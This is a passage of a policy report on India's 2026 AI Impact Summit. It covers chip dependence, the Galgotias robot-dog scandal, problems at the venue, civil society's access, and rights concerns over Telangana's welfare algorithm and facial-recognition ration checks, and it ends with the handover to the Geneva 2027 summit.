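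An essay in the Carnegie India collection adds that more datasets alone will not fix the language problem, since a dataset depends on who writes in a language, who digitises the text and who helps collect it. For instance, a model trained on too little Marathi text may answer a question about local law fluently but rely on the reasoning in English sources. AI policy would therefore also include paying community archives and speakers.

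### The dependence on imported chips

India still depends on other countries when it trains models at home, because it imports the GPUs. Digital India acknowledges that these are "primarily manufactured in one country", which must be Taiwan, where Nvidia and AMD have their best chips made. The US government can also restrict sales of American-designed chips. The caps on India's purchases that Mainkar describes as current were part of a Biden-era framework that Trump repealed, but a later administration could bring back something similar.

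S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the IT ministry, wants an Indian GPU within two years, according to IANS's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026). India could conceivably design one in that time, but it could not manufacture a competitive one domestically. The large chip factory planned for Dholera, in Gujarat, is designed for circuits of 28 nanometres and above, several generations behind those in Nvidia's H100. An Indian GPU would probably be made in Taiwan, as the H100 is. It would also need software good enough to persuade developers to switch from Nvidia's.

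Konark Bhandari, writing in the collection by Singh and colleagues, thinks India should stop aiming for complete self-sufficiency and make itself necessary to others. He suggests packaging and testing chips, which involves mounting finished silicon in a protective case, connecting it and checking that it works, and is less demanding than making frontier GPUs. Bhandari would start with CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside GPUs, because data centres are using more of them as AI companies devote more of their computing to answering users. India already has experience of electronics supply chains through Apple, whose production there accounts for $50 billion in exports. If foreign companies came to rely on Indian plants, India would have leverage when it needed GPUs.

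ANI reports that by August India's government had approved 12 semiconductor projects worth 1.64 lakh crore rupees (about $17 billion), three of which were in commercial production. The plan is a realistic way to create jobs and skills. It is less convincing as a source of leverage, because other countries can also enter a stage that India can enter fairly easily, and Taiwan, China and Malaysia already have large packaging industries. A buyer that can move its orders to Malaysia has little reason to give India better terms on GPUs. India would need a speciality that few other countries could match, and Bhandari does not show that CPU packaging is one.

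## What happened with the Chinese robot dog, and what else went wrong at the venue?

On the second day of the exhibition, a staff member from Galgotias University, a private university near Delhi, told the state broadcaster that the university had developed a robot dog. The university had bought the robot from a Chinese company, and the next day the organisers ordered the university to leave. This embarrassed the government, which was using the week to promote Indian technology, and opposition parties immediately raised the issue. Poor organisation affected far more people, especially on the first day, when security staff shut exhibitors out of the hall for about six hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Bill Gates withdrew as speakers, and police detained opposition activists after a protest inside the venue.

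### A robot called Orion

The robot walked about and gestured to visitors, and was one of the expo's biggest attractions, according to The Tribune's *Galgotias made to exit AI summit over robodog*. On Tuesday 17 February, a communications professor at the stall introduced it as "Orion" to DD News, the state television channel. The professor said the university's Centre of Excellence had developed it, and that the university had invested more than 350 crore rupees (about $38 million) in AI.

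People who saw the video online soon recognised the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot widely used in research and teaching. Roy (2026) reported in *India’s AI embarrassment when robot dog made in China put on display* that its Chinese maker sells it from $1,600. In India it costs 2–3 lakh rupees, or roughly $2,200–3,200, according to NDTV's *'These Robot Dogs Are Chinese, Not Indian'*.

On Wednesday S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the IT ministry, confirmed that the organisers had told the university to leave. He avoided saying who was at fault and told reporters that "we just don't want the controversy", according to Alt News' fact-check *Galgotias fiasco*, the fullest account of the affair. Abhishek Singh, the head of the IndiaAI Mission, said more bluntly, "They misled. The whole world is here," as quoted in Tabla's *Government warns against misinformation after Galgotias robodog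 row*. The stall lost power, and staff and students packed up and left.

A second claim from the same television interview was then discredited. The professor had presented "India's first drone soccer arena" and said the university had done all the engineering itself. (In drone soccer, players fly drones inside ball-shaped cages through a hoop.) NDTV's *After Chinese Robot Dogs Row, Another Galgotias Claim Questioned Online* reported that social media users had identified the drone as a Striker V3 ARF, which anyone can buy. Alt News used an image search to trace it to Helsel Group, a South Korean company. The evidence is slightly weaker than for the robot, because Alt News relied on a close resemblance and the university had confirmed the origin of the robot but not the drone. Helsel sells the drone partly assembled, so students may have put this one together without designing it.

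### The university's explanations

The university and its staff gave several accounts in two days.

| Date | Who | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | The professor, on DD News | The Centre of Excellence developed the robot |
| 17 February | The university, on X | It bought the robot from Unitree for students to experiment with, and never claimed to have built it |
| 17 February | The university, in a later statement | The criticism was a "propaganda campaign" that could harm students' morale |
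| 18 February | The professor | "I could not convey well what I wanted to say"; the maker's branding was still on the robot |
| 18 February | The registrar | The professor may have confused "develop" with "development" |
| 18 February, 5:04 pm | The university, in a signed apology | Its representative was "ill-informed" and had no permission to speak to the press |

The television interview, which was still available online, showed that the second account was false, and X users attached a correction to the post. The registrar said, "We didn't develop it. We worked on its development," according to The Statesman's *Galgotias University robodog row fallout*. He also said that "maybe" the robot came from China, although the university had named Unitree as the seller a day earlier.

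The talk of "development" could be partly true. A laboratory that buys a Go2 and writes new software for it is doing real research, and the university could have shown such work honestly. It said that students were testing the robot's limits and that the robot would return to a campus lab after two days on display. But the statements quoted in these reports do not mention any program or study that the students had completed.

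It remains unclear whether the university meant to deceive anyone. In its apology, it denied any "institutional intent to misrepresent" and blamed one person, who taught communications in the management school and had no training in AI. A nervous or enthusiastic speaker can easily say more than they know. But somebody had given the robot an Indian identity before the interview, since "Orion" was an acronym for "Operational Robotic Intelligence Node". The similar claim about the drone also makes it less likely that the speaker simply confused two words.

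Mishra (2026) reports in *Galgotias Issues Clarification* that the university ordered an internal inquiry and said it had not suspended the professor. No findings appear to have been published.

### The minister's deleted post

The university's claim also spread through government posts. The IT ministry posted part of the DD News report on X, and Vaishnaw, the IT minister, shared pictures of the robot in a post praising "Bharat's sovereign models" (Bharat is the Hindi name for India). Alt News found that the ministry, the minister and DD News later deleted their posts.

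That evening the government's fact-checking unit denied that Vaishnaw had called the robot Indian, according to News On AIR's *Govt Refutes Claim about Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw’s statement at AI Summit* (2026). The unit was responding to a post from an account called "China Pulse" (Business Today's *PIB debunks Chinese media claim on minister*, 2026).

The denial is probably correct but narrow. No report quotes Vaishnaw explicitly saying that the robot was Indian. But people who saw it in a post about India's sovereign technology would naturally have assumed it was, and the denial did not address the deleted post.

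### Why a small incident travelled so far

The false claim about a $1,600 robot was an unusual story for the BBC and Al Jazeera, and it reached them partly because it was easy to understand. Anyone could compare a photograph of "Orion" with one from Unitree's catalogue and see that they matched, while few viewers can judge whether an Indian language model is any good.

The robot also left the government open to criticism on self-reliance, where it was most vulnerable. Modi has made *Aatmanirbhar Bharat*, or "self-reliant India", a central slogan, and the expo was meant to show that India could build advanced technology instead of just buying it. Galgotias staff even cited the slogan in their defence. Many Indians see China as a rival and worry about depending on its products, so showing a Chinese robot with an Indian name was especially damaging. Two officials told Roy that the incident had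 embarrassed the country.

The opposition Congress party said the government had "made a laughing stock of India globally" and accused Vaishnaw of promoting Chinese robots. Its leader in the lower house, Rahul Gandhi, called the summit a "disorganised PR spectacle". Mahua Moitra, an MP from another opposition party, told Vaishnaw to resign.

The university's links to the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) gave these critics more to criticise. Newslaundry's *The making of Galgotias* (2026) describes frequent contact between the university's leaders and senior BJP figures, and reports that Modi gave the university an award in 2014, when he was chief minister of Gujarat. Yogi Adityanath, the BJP chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, where the university is based, publicly praised it a few months before the summit. These links help explain why the row became political so quickly, but they are not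 evidence that anyone in the party knew where the robot came from.

In Uttar Pradesh, opposition legislators demanded an inquiry and said the university should lose its official recognition if it was at fault. The Speaker of the state assembly refused a formal debate because the central government had organised the summit in Delhi, according to *Samajwadi Party calls Galgotias University’s robot dog display ‘mockery of UP’* (Ahmed, 2026). The deputy speaker later let members raise the matter. The Speaker's reason holds for the summit but not for the university, which is in the state.

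### How much does one stall matter?

The obvious reply to the critics is that Galgotias was one of more than 300 exhibitors. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, later told parliament there were more than 900 companies, start-ups and academic bodies, according to Rediff's *Galgotias University Removed from AI Expo* (2026). He probably added the 600 or so start-ups to the 300 main exhibitors. On either count, one exhibitor's false claim is almost no evidence about the others. Indian developers launched their own language models that week, and Indian companies also make robot dogs. Several of these companies raced their robots in Bengaluru in November, and a robot called Param won, according to Rediff's *Indian Quadruped Robots Showcase Advanced Capabilities At Bengaluru Tech Summit* (2026).

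This defends Indian technology well, but the organisers less so. They could not have inspected every product in ten exhibition halls closely, and Krishnan said that the expo relied on exhibitors' good faith. But the ministry and the minister chose to promote this particular exhibit, and an image search would have taken a minute. The mistake hurt genuine Indian start-ups, because reporters who might have written about them were writing about the robot.

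After the row, Krishnan told exhibitors to show only their own work and follow "a set code". No written code or new checking procedure has been found. Chirag Paswan, a central government minister, called the affair a "major lapse" and promised a decision on further action after the summit, according to IANS's *'Major lapse'*. When Prasada reported to parliament in late March, the only penalty he mentioned was the university's removal from the expo.

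The affair does not seem to have kept Galgotias out of robotics. In November 2026 the university hosted a national robotics championship, opened by a former senior official of India's defence research agency. India Education Diary's *India Needs Engineers Who Build Advanced Systems, Not Just Use Them* (2026) takes its title from remarks there by Dhruv Galgotia, a member of the family behind the university.

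### Queues, closed gates and missing devices

The worst day for most visitors was Monday 16 February. About 80,000 people arrived at once, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, and the QR codes on some of their passes failed. Some people went without food or water for long periods, and staff refused to let others in or out for hours. One founder said food vendors would not take cards or UPI, India's phone payment system, and sent customers to overloaded cash counters.

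*Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (Nolan, 2026) reported that security staff cleared exhibitors from the hall without warning at around midday because Modi was coming to open the expo. The gates stayed shut until about 6 pm, and tempers rose between the police and the people waiting outside. Modi's visit was on the published programme, so the organisers could have told exhibitors about the closure in advance. The exhibitors lost about half of their first day, and many had paid to be there. The organisers earned about 67 crore rupees from exhibition space, according to Business Today's *RTI reveals Rs 67 crore earned from India AI Impact Expo 2026* (2026). That is slightly more than the 65 crore the government said it had spent on the summit by early March.

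Dhananjay Yadav, founder of the Indian company NeoSapien, left his wearable AI devices on display during the closure after hearing that the area was secure. "Later we found out that our wearables were stolen," he wrote, as quoted in The Wire's *Long Queues, Poor Planning and Allegations of Theft*. Police reviewed security camera footage and recovered the devices. Roy reports that several exhibitors complained of thefts, and that the organisers said they had returned the items.

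The next day, Vaishnaw said, "If anybody has faced any problems yesterday, we apologise for that." He added that a "war room" was working on improvements and that the event was now running smoothly, according to Business Today's *If anybody has faced any problems* (2026). Congress president Mallikarjun Kharge accused the government of mismanagement, according to Outlook India's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Apologises for AI Summit Troubles*.

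Some of the problems lasted all week. Police closed roads so that leaders and company heads could cross the city quickly, which left everyone else stuck in traffic. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the scientific report on AI safety, addressed an event at the Canadian embassy by video after 45 minutes at a roadblock. Sara Hooker, who runs the AI company Adaption Labs, missed a dinner with Modi after four hours in traffic. Nolan also describes poor phone reception and a ban on keys, laptops and earbuds that guards enforced unevenly.

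The venue closed to the public on Thursday 19 February, which annoyed people who had registered for that day. The extra day on Saturday gave some of them another chance to attend, but was little use to anyone who had already booked a journey home.

The large crowd was partly a sign of success, and organisers of a free event cannot know exactly how many people will come. But heavy security made the crowding much worse, and its effects were easier to predict because the organisers knew which leaders were coming and when.

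### Speakers who did not come

Huang, whose company, Nvidia, designs most of the chips used to train AI models, cancelled a few days before he was due to speak. Nvidia's managing director for South Asia later said Huang was ill. Jay Puri, a senior executive, led the company's delegation instead.

Gates pulled out on Thursday, hours before his keynote and only days after the Gates Foundation had confirmed that he would attend. The foundation said that he wanted "to ensure the focus remains on the AI Summit's key priorities", as Jett and Perlo reported. Gates was facing renewed questions about his past contact with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, after the US Justice Department released emails between Epstein and foundation staff. He has said that he and Epstein discussed only charitable work and that meeting him was an error of judgement. The foundation did not mention Epstein in its statement,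 but the questions about him were probably the distraction it had in mind.

Less famous speakers also missed their sessions. Several complained that the organisers had told them the time and place too late, and some panels went ahead with a speaker missing.

### The protest in the exhibition hall

On 20 February, members of the Indian Youth Congress, the Congress party's youth wing, protested inside the venue, some of them shirtless. They chanted that the prime minister was "compromised" and criticised India's recent trade deal with the United States. On 22 February a court sent four of the protesters to police custody, and they received bail on 2 March.

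A BJP spokesman accused Congress of trying to defame India in front of the world, and said it should have protested at the BJP's office or outside Modi's. Harish Rawat, a senior Congress politician, replied that the BJP had protested around the Commonwealth Games when it was in opposition, and that somebody had to warn that AI might become a tool of a few people. Rawat's point about AI was reasonable, but the protesters had not been chanting about that.

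The BJP then held its own street protests. eKantipur's *Chinese robotics controversy* (2026), from Nepal, presented these as a response to Congress's use of the robot affair, though anger at the previous day's protest was probably at least as important. At the closing press conference, Vaishnaw said young visitors had rejected the "negative politics" of Congress, and thanked the Delhi police. In the same statement, recorded by Digital Watch, he mentioned "some bad choices" and people coming into the exhibition, and said the government had taken "immediate action" against anyone who tried to demean the work of Indian start-ups and engineers. It is unclear whether he meant the protesters, Galgotias or both.

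## Who had a voice at the summit, and what did rights groups object to?

Governments controlled the wording of the declaration, and company heads had much better access to the leaders than campaigners, unions or academics did. Civil society groups took part in consultations, spoke on panels and held their own large meetings, but the organisers kept them out on the day the leaders met. Amnesty International and other rights groups complained that the summit did nothing to stop harmful uses of AI, including by Indian authorities. The best-documented example is in the state of Telangana, where an algorithm wrongly marked some poor families as too well off for subsidised food.

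### Did companies have the same standing as governments?

The day before the summit opened, Gupta (2026) argued in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* that the event's structure gave multinational companies "parity with sovereign governments". Gupta, a lawyer who founded the Indian digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, pointed out that company heads had a roundtable with Modi, while labour leaders and human rights defenders had nothing comparable.

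| Group | Where it took part | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Talks on the draft, leaders' plenary | The declaration's wording, and whether to endorse it |
| Company heads | Opening ceremony, CEO roundtable | Whether to sign the company pledges, and where to invest |
| Civil society and researchers | Consultations, expert groups, panels, satellite events | Nothing directly, but they could advise |
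| Trade unions | No high-level forum | Nothing, as far as is known |

The criticism that companies had parity with governments is wrong about the declaration. The Council of the European Union restricted the distribution of the draft it sent to member states. Companies and campaign groups could lobby governments about the text but had no right to see it. The wording was also nearly final nine days before the CEO roundtable. On 20 February, Vaishnaw still declined to tell reporters what the declaration contained, according to eNCA, so the public had no chance to comment before governments endorsed it.

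Gupta's claims about access and bargaining power are better supported. The companies could refuse any pledge they disliked, and they could offer more investment than most of the governments present. The declaration also endorses "industry-led voluntary measures", which suits them, though no known document shows that they asked for the phrase.

Gupta's analysis of 793 public events found that government bodies helped to organise about 40%, companies and industry associations another 35%, and everyone else roughly a quarter. Organisers usually choose an event's subject, though they don't determine everything its speakers say. Kapoor found that the 500 or more sessions included little or no discussion of job losses, bias in welfare systems, or the working conditions of people who label AI training data.

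The summit was nevertheless easier to enter than its predecessors. Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, the former White House science official, praised it as the first in the series that was not invitation-only. Nelson also criticised the exclusion of civil society on 19 February, when the leaders and company heads attended. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a distant room. Ramadan also began that week, which made it harder for many Muslims to attend.

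### What the consultations and civil society meetings produced

The Carnegie Endowment, whose Indian centre was a partner of one working group, calls the summit's design "deeply consultative", citing contact with more than 500 organisations and meetings in cities including Cape Town, Oslo and Tokyo. The consultations included some critics of the technology industry. IT for Change, an Indian group that campaigns for fairer digital policy, took part in three, on skills, efficient AI and access to AI resources.

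It is much harder to tell what this advice changed. The most specific claim comes from the Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities*. The Initiative, which brings together companies, academics and rights groups, and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi contributed to two expert groups. The Initiative believes this helped shape the companies' pledge on testing models in more languages. That is plausible, but it does not identify any wording that changed as a result.

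The two organisations also ran the largest civil society meetings of the week. The first, on 16 February, left out governments and companies so that campaigners, academics and funders could share research and prepare for the summit. The second, on 17 February, was an official satellite event with more than 400 participants from over 55 countries.

Of the 360 people in the organisers' breakdown of the second meeting, 40% came from civil society, 15% from foundations, 13% from governments, and 10% each from industry and academia. Google and Amazon were among the sponsors. The week's main forum for civil society therefore relied partly on money from companies whose power many of the participants wanted to limit, though this doesn't discredit the discussions.

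Participants discussed audits, complaints procedures and how to turn principles into enforceable rules. The organisers drew six general conclusions, including that civil society should help set agendas and that future meetings should produce concrete results, but reported no commitment by any government or company. The main practical benefit was probably the contacts people made. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group that attended, valued the coordination between groups from the Global South but said they had little space in the official event (*AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

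*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), which two of the organisers helped write, describes a "participation paradox" in which hosts invite civil society to speak but not to set agendas or make decisions. TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights group, agrees in *AI Impact Summit 2026* that few formal mechanisms carried outside advice into the final texts, but it found the summit's casebooks and working-group documents useful for public institutions.

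Labour had even less influence. The summit had a working group on skills, but retraining does not help a delivery driver whose app cuts his pay or closes his account without explanation. No trade union is known to have helped draft the summit's documents.

### What Amnesty objected to

In *Global/India* (2026), issued as the conference ended, Amnesty International criticized world leaders for praising India's technology while ignoring its use for surveillance and automated decisions about welfare. It also said the AI summits had proved "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at securing binding protection for people's rights. Amnesty wanted governments to ban technologies that are incompatible with human rights and give the public a real say in the rest.

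Amnesty also said that strong civil society involvement was "woefully absent from the start". This goes too far, given the consultations and satellite events, but it is a fair description of who made the decisions.

JURIST includes predictive policing among Amnesty's concerns, but Amnesty's statement does not mention it. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a report written with the Internet Freedom Foundation, makes the detailed case against predictive policing. For almost a decade, Delhi police have used a system that predicts crime hotspots from police records, emergency calls and satellite images. A study of the system between 2017 and 2019 found that the data reflected past caste, religious and class bias. Police patrol the predicted areas more heavily and so record more crime there, which makes the next prediction look correct.

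The same report describes a tool that the state of Maharashtra is developing to screen for suspected Bangladeshi immigrants by their speech. The state's chief minister said it was 60% accurate and would reach 100% within months. Linguists doubt such a tool can work, because people on both sides of the border speak the same dialects of Bengali.

At 60% accuracy, the tool could flag many more Indian citizens than Bangladeshis. If police tested 1,000 Bengali speakers, of whom 50 were Bangladeshi and 950 Indian, and the tool was right 60% of the time for both groups, it would flag 30 Bangladeshis and 380 Indians. More than nine in ten of those flagged would be Indian citizens.

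### How Telangana's algorithm took away food cards

Telangana's system, Samagra Vedika, combines records from up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. The state built it for the Hyderabad police in 2016 and later used it to check who qualified for welfare. A family that owns a car, for instance, cannot have a food security card, which entitles poor households to rice for about one rupee a kilogram instead of 40.

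The databases often spell the same person's name or address differently, so the system has to estimate which records belong together. Amnesty International (2024) explains the technique, called entity resolution, in three steps:

1. The software cleans the records and groups those that might match. Without this step, comparing all 380 million records available to the state would mean checking about 72 quadrillion pairs.
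2. It compares names, addresses, birth dates and other details, and scores how likely each pair is to be the same person.
3. It groups the records that it judges to belong to one person.

It is hard to decide how close a match must be. Software that is too strict misses a car owner whose name has two spellings, and software that is too loose records one man's car as another's.

The second error affected the family of Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living in Hyderabad. The system confused her husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024). Officials could overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, but they rejected her application in 2021 without visiting her home. After she found the car's real owner,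 officials accepted that the system had made a mistake but refused her again, saying her family earned too much, which was also untrue.

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards without notice between 2014 and 2019. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancellations in person. By July the state had received 491,899 applications for a check and processed 205,734 of them. It approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed.

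That percentage does not apply to all 1.86 million cards. People who had lost a card unfairly were probably more likely to apply, and some cancellations came before the algorithm. But many eligible families may never have heard about the checks, and Bee's case shows that officials could refuse someone even after admitting the error. If the state approved the remaining applications at the same rate, the total would be about 37,000 families.

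Jayesh Ranjan, the state's top IT official, said the old system of home visits relied on officials' discretion and led to corruption, while Samagra Vedika was transparent and accountable. Corruption was a real problem, but the transparency claim is hard to accept. The state refused to release the source code because the company that made the software had rights over it, and Amnesty had to abandon an audit for lack of access. Ranjan also said that journalists had found only one genuine applicant who was excluded, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, but the state's own checks had already found thousands.

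According to South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026), rights groups asked Telangana in July 2026 to drop its plan to go further with a "unified card". The card would use AI to track each person's welfare record and remove the "human interface" from decisions.

Modi's party has never governed Telangana, so this case alone is weak evidence about his government's use of AI. However, The News Minute reported that the central government issued the 2016 directive that led to the cancellations. The central government is also directly responsible for a newer system that, since July 2025, has required pregnant women and new mothers to pass a face scan to collect food rations. Rizwan (2026), in *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, found women whose faces no longer matched identity photographs taken years earlier.

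By the end of 2025, 27.9 million of 47.3 million eligible people (59%) had received rations through the scans, although Rizwan gives 52.7%. The software did not reject all the others, since some centres had no food and many women could not complete an earlier identity check. The Press Information Bureau says such checks prevent leakage and false entries. South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports that nearly 98% of beneficiaries had completed verification by June 2026, but that the ministry gave no figures for people whose food it had delayed or denied.

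The workers who distribute the rations have partly succeeded in changing this system. About 10,000 of them protested in the state of Karnataka in December 2025, and a delegation met ministry officials. On 11 February, five days before the summit, the ministry began accepting other identity documents for pregnant and nursing women, though a supervisor must approve each case. Unions are not known to have won anything as definite from the summit.

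### Does India offer a third model?

Indian officials often present their approach as a "third way" between America's reliance on companies and China's state control. The state builds shared digital systems, such as the Aadhaar identity scheme, and private firms offer services on top of them. Kushang Mishra (2026), in *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, argues that this gives companies too large a role in public services. He notes that Google and Walmart dominate India's payment system, and that Aadhaar has cut some people off from food subsidies.

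In *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, Sinha (2026) adds that the third way has produced few rules. This matters because other governments may copy the systems before anyone has fixed their faults. Several Indian states have already built databases like Telangana's. The EU bans most live use of facial recognition by police in public places, and several American states restrict it, while India has no law specific to facial recognition.

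But India differs from China in that its Supreme Court ordered a state government to recheck nearly two million decisions, and journalists were able to investigate the results. This protection came years too late for Bee, but it is part of what India could offer other countries.

The government and its supporters respond to such criticism by emphasising access. According to Digital Watch, Vaishnaw said at his closing briefing that AI's benefits should reach every citizen, and cited a world record for involving 250,000 students. Rodriguez, in *Shaping a Pro-Human AI Future*, sees the huge attendance as a sign of what holding the summit in the Global South meant. Mishra also credits the organisers with inviting teachers, students and small business owners, and mentions a new multilingual AI tool for farmers. The summit's language pledge and its casebook on disability support this argument too.

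These efforts matter for rights too, because a public service that works only in English excludes most Indians. But they widen access to AI's benefits, while Amnesty objected to how officials use AI on people. For example, a farming app in ten languages doesn't help a woman who has lost her food card and cannot find out why.

Ajey Lele, writing in The Wire, defends the voluntary declaration as a pragmatic first step, because a push for binding rules might have driven away the most important countries and companies. But he criticises it for omitting surveillance, algorithmic bias and any acknowledgement that binding rules will eventually be necessary. His defence is reasonable for an international text, but it does not apply to India's own welfare systems, which the government could regulate without international agreement.

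### Which objections apply to every AI summit?

| Objection | New Delhi | Earlier summits |
|---|---|---|
| No binding rules or monitoring | Yes | Also true of all three |
| Civil society has little say in decisions | Yes, despite wide consultation | Few groups at Bletchley; a steering committee in Paris, but restricted access to the main event |
| The host uses the summit to promote its industry | Yes | Especially true of Paris |
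| The declaration omits human rights | Yes | No, all three mentioned them |
| The host's own use of AI undermines its message | Yes, on welfare and policing | Not part of these complaints |

Hickok and colleagues trace the first two problems to the summit series, which has no secretariat and no system for checking whether anyone kept their promises. The third problem also arose at the Paris summit. The AI Now Institute (2026) recalls that news coverage there centred on Macron's promotion of French AI companies, even though public-interest AI was an official theme.

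India was responsible for the closed day on 19 February, the poor slot for Nelson's panel and a draft that left out human rights. But adding a sentence on rights might not have changed much. Gupta points out that when India chaired the G20 in 2023, it secured a framework for digital public systems that included human rights and transparency. In the same period it passed its data protection law, which weakens citizens' right to information.

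A host could fix some of the procedural problems without a treaty. Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* asks future hosts to publish a timetable and all written submissions, give outside groups a formal part in drafting, and explain how their advice affected the result. That explanation would take little effort and would show whether a consultation with 500 organisations had changed the text at all.

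## What has later AI diplomacy taken from New Delhi?

Later AI diplomacy has taken up some of New Delhi's themes, especially wider access to AI, but hardly any of its instruments. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the plans it published in August 2026 do not mention any New Delhi platform, charter or pledge. The UN's new scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance share several of the declaration's priorities, but the UN had chosen those subjects before the summit. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed an agreement on AI safety outside the summit series.

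### How one host hands over to the next

A government that wants to host a summit volunteers early and works with the current host. Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, did this eight months before New Delhi (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). In January 2026 it confirmed the offer and said it had the money, but left the final decision to the meeting in Delhi (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). At that meeting, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, told leaders that Switzerland was "ready to host the next summit" and that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026). No vote or formal selection procedure is known.

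This method costs little, and it has produced a host every time. But no permanent staff track promises from one summit to the next, so each new host decides whether to ask about them. It has little reason to, because it gets credit for its own announcements, and reporting that another country's platform has no users would embarrass a government it wants to invite.

Summits have still produced promises that fall due by the next one. In Seoul, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and Velasco and colleagues consider this regular schedule essential for turning discussions into firm commitments. Findings under the New Delhi usage pledge are likewise due by the Geneva summit, but the deadline will have little effect unless somebody there checks who has met it.

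### What Switzerland plans for Geneva

The Swiss Federal Council set out its plans for the 2027 Geneva AI Summit on 12 August 2026. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all" and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", according to the council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN (the particle physics laboratory near Geneva) until 2025, will coordinate the preparations.

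The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs (roughly $7.5 million). The Indian government said that by March it had spent close to that amount on a much larger event. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, expects the Swiss event to succeed despite its rather small budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). Sponsors may contribute, but the Swiss government says their money will not affect the agenda or the political outcomes.

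The first priority continues New Delhi's emphasis on sharing the benefits of AI. The second brings back the word "safe", but "safe use" could mean a hospital using a diagnostic tool carefully rather than a lab testing a frontier model before release. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office, says the framework is deliberately open enough to adapt as AI develops.

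In February, Parmelin had described a more ambitious summit. He said it would focus on international law and help build commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. He also urged smaller countries to "organise" so that a few major powers would not control AI governance. The August plans do not mention international law. Switzerland may have worried that a summit on global rules would keep the United States away, but it has not explained the change.

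Switzerland was also cautious in naming its event the "Geneva AI Summit". Earlier hosts had put "safety", "action" or "impact" in their titles. Katharina Frey, an AI adviser at the Swiss foreign ministry, told ThePrint that the name suited the country's neutrality.

The plans leave out New Delhi's platform for inclusion, even though Switzerland co-chaired the working group behind it. They don't mention the companies' usage pledge either. Switzerland could still add both, since Parmelin said in October that his government was refining the themes.

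The UN's part in the Geneva summit is unclear. *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI, says that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and other UN partners will co-host, but this is not in the official Swiss plans. ANI may have confused the summit with AI for Good, the ITU's annual conference, where Rösti was speaking. The two events will take place alongside each other in 2027, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, which means many UN officials will be in the city anyway.

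Outside groups have had some early chances to advise. In April two senior Swiss officials helped to run an invitation-only roundtable, and the organisers received 55 written submissions, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026). The rules for both barred the report from naming who had proposed what. People speak more freely under such a rule, but outsiders can't trace whose advice reached the government. The Global Network Initiative had asked future hosts to make that possible. A series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" is open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

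### What India and Switzerland have agreed since

Parmelin returned to New Delhi on a state visit in October 2026. He called India "a key partner" for Geneva and promised "continuity between the two summits and beyond", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). But his example of how Switzerland would build on India's work was the International Computation and AI Network, a Swiss-backed project to share computing and research. That project began in 2024 and isn't one of the New Delhi instruments. Parmelin will also have left the presidency by June, because Swiss presidents serve for one year.

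India and Switzerland discussed cooperation before the Geneva summit, according to Open Magazine's *India–Switzerland Talks Put $100-Billion Investment Goal, AI and Ukraine in Focus* (2026). They signed five agreements, including ones on migration, exchanges of young professionals and transport, according to The New Indian Express' *India, Switzerland sign five pacts to deepen trade, investment ties* (2026). IANS's *India, Switzerland double down on trade, infra, and innovation ties* (2026) adds innovation and technology transfer to the subjects. These could include AI, but there is no known agreement specifically on it.

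An official pre-summit roundtable in Bengaluru, described on 2 December in Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties* (2026), came closest to continuing New Delhi's agenda. Officials, researchers and companies discussed energy use in data centres and wider access to computing, both subjects of the New Delhi Declaration. They also discussed data governance, and India presented a system that lets people control who may use their personal data. Switzerland can offer Apertus, an open language model built by its public universities. The participants only identified possible areas for cooperation, though a joint project on Indian languages would make sense.

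### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, six months before the summit. DFRLab finds it striking that the New Delhi Declaration mentions neither, since the UN intends them to be its main venues for evidence on AI and for coordination between governments.

The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Like the UN's climate panel, they assess existing research rather than run experiments, and they cover AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two co-chairs, also leads the International AI Safety Report. The panel's subject is broader than the report's, so the two could sensibly divide the work, but ministries with few staff may be unsure which publication to read.

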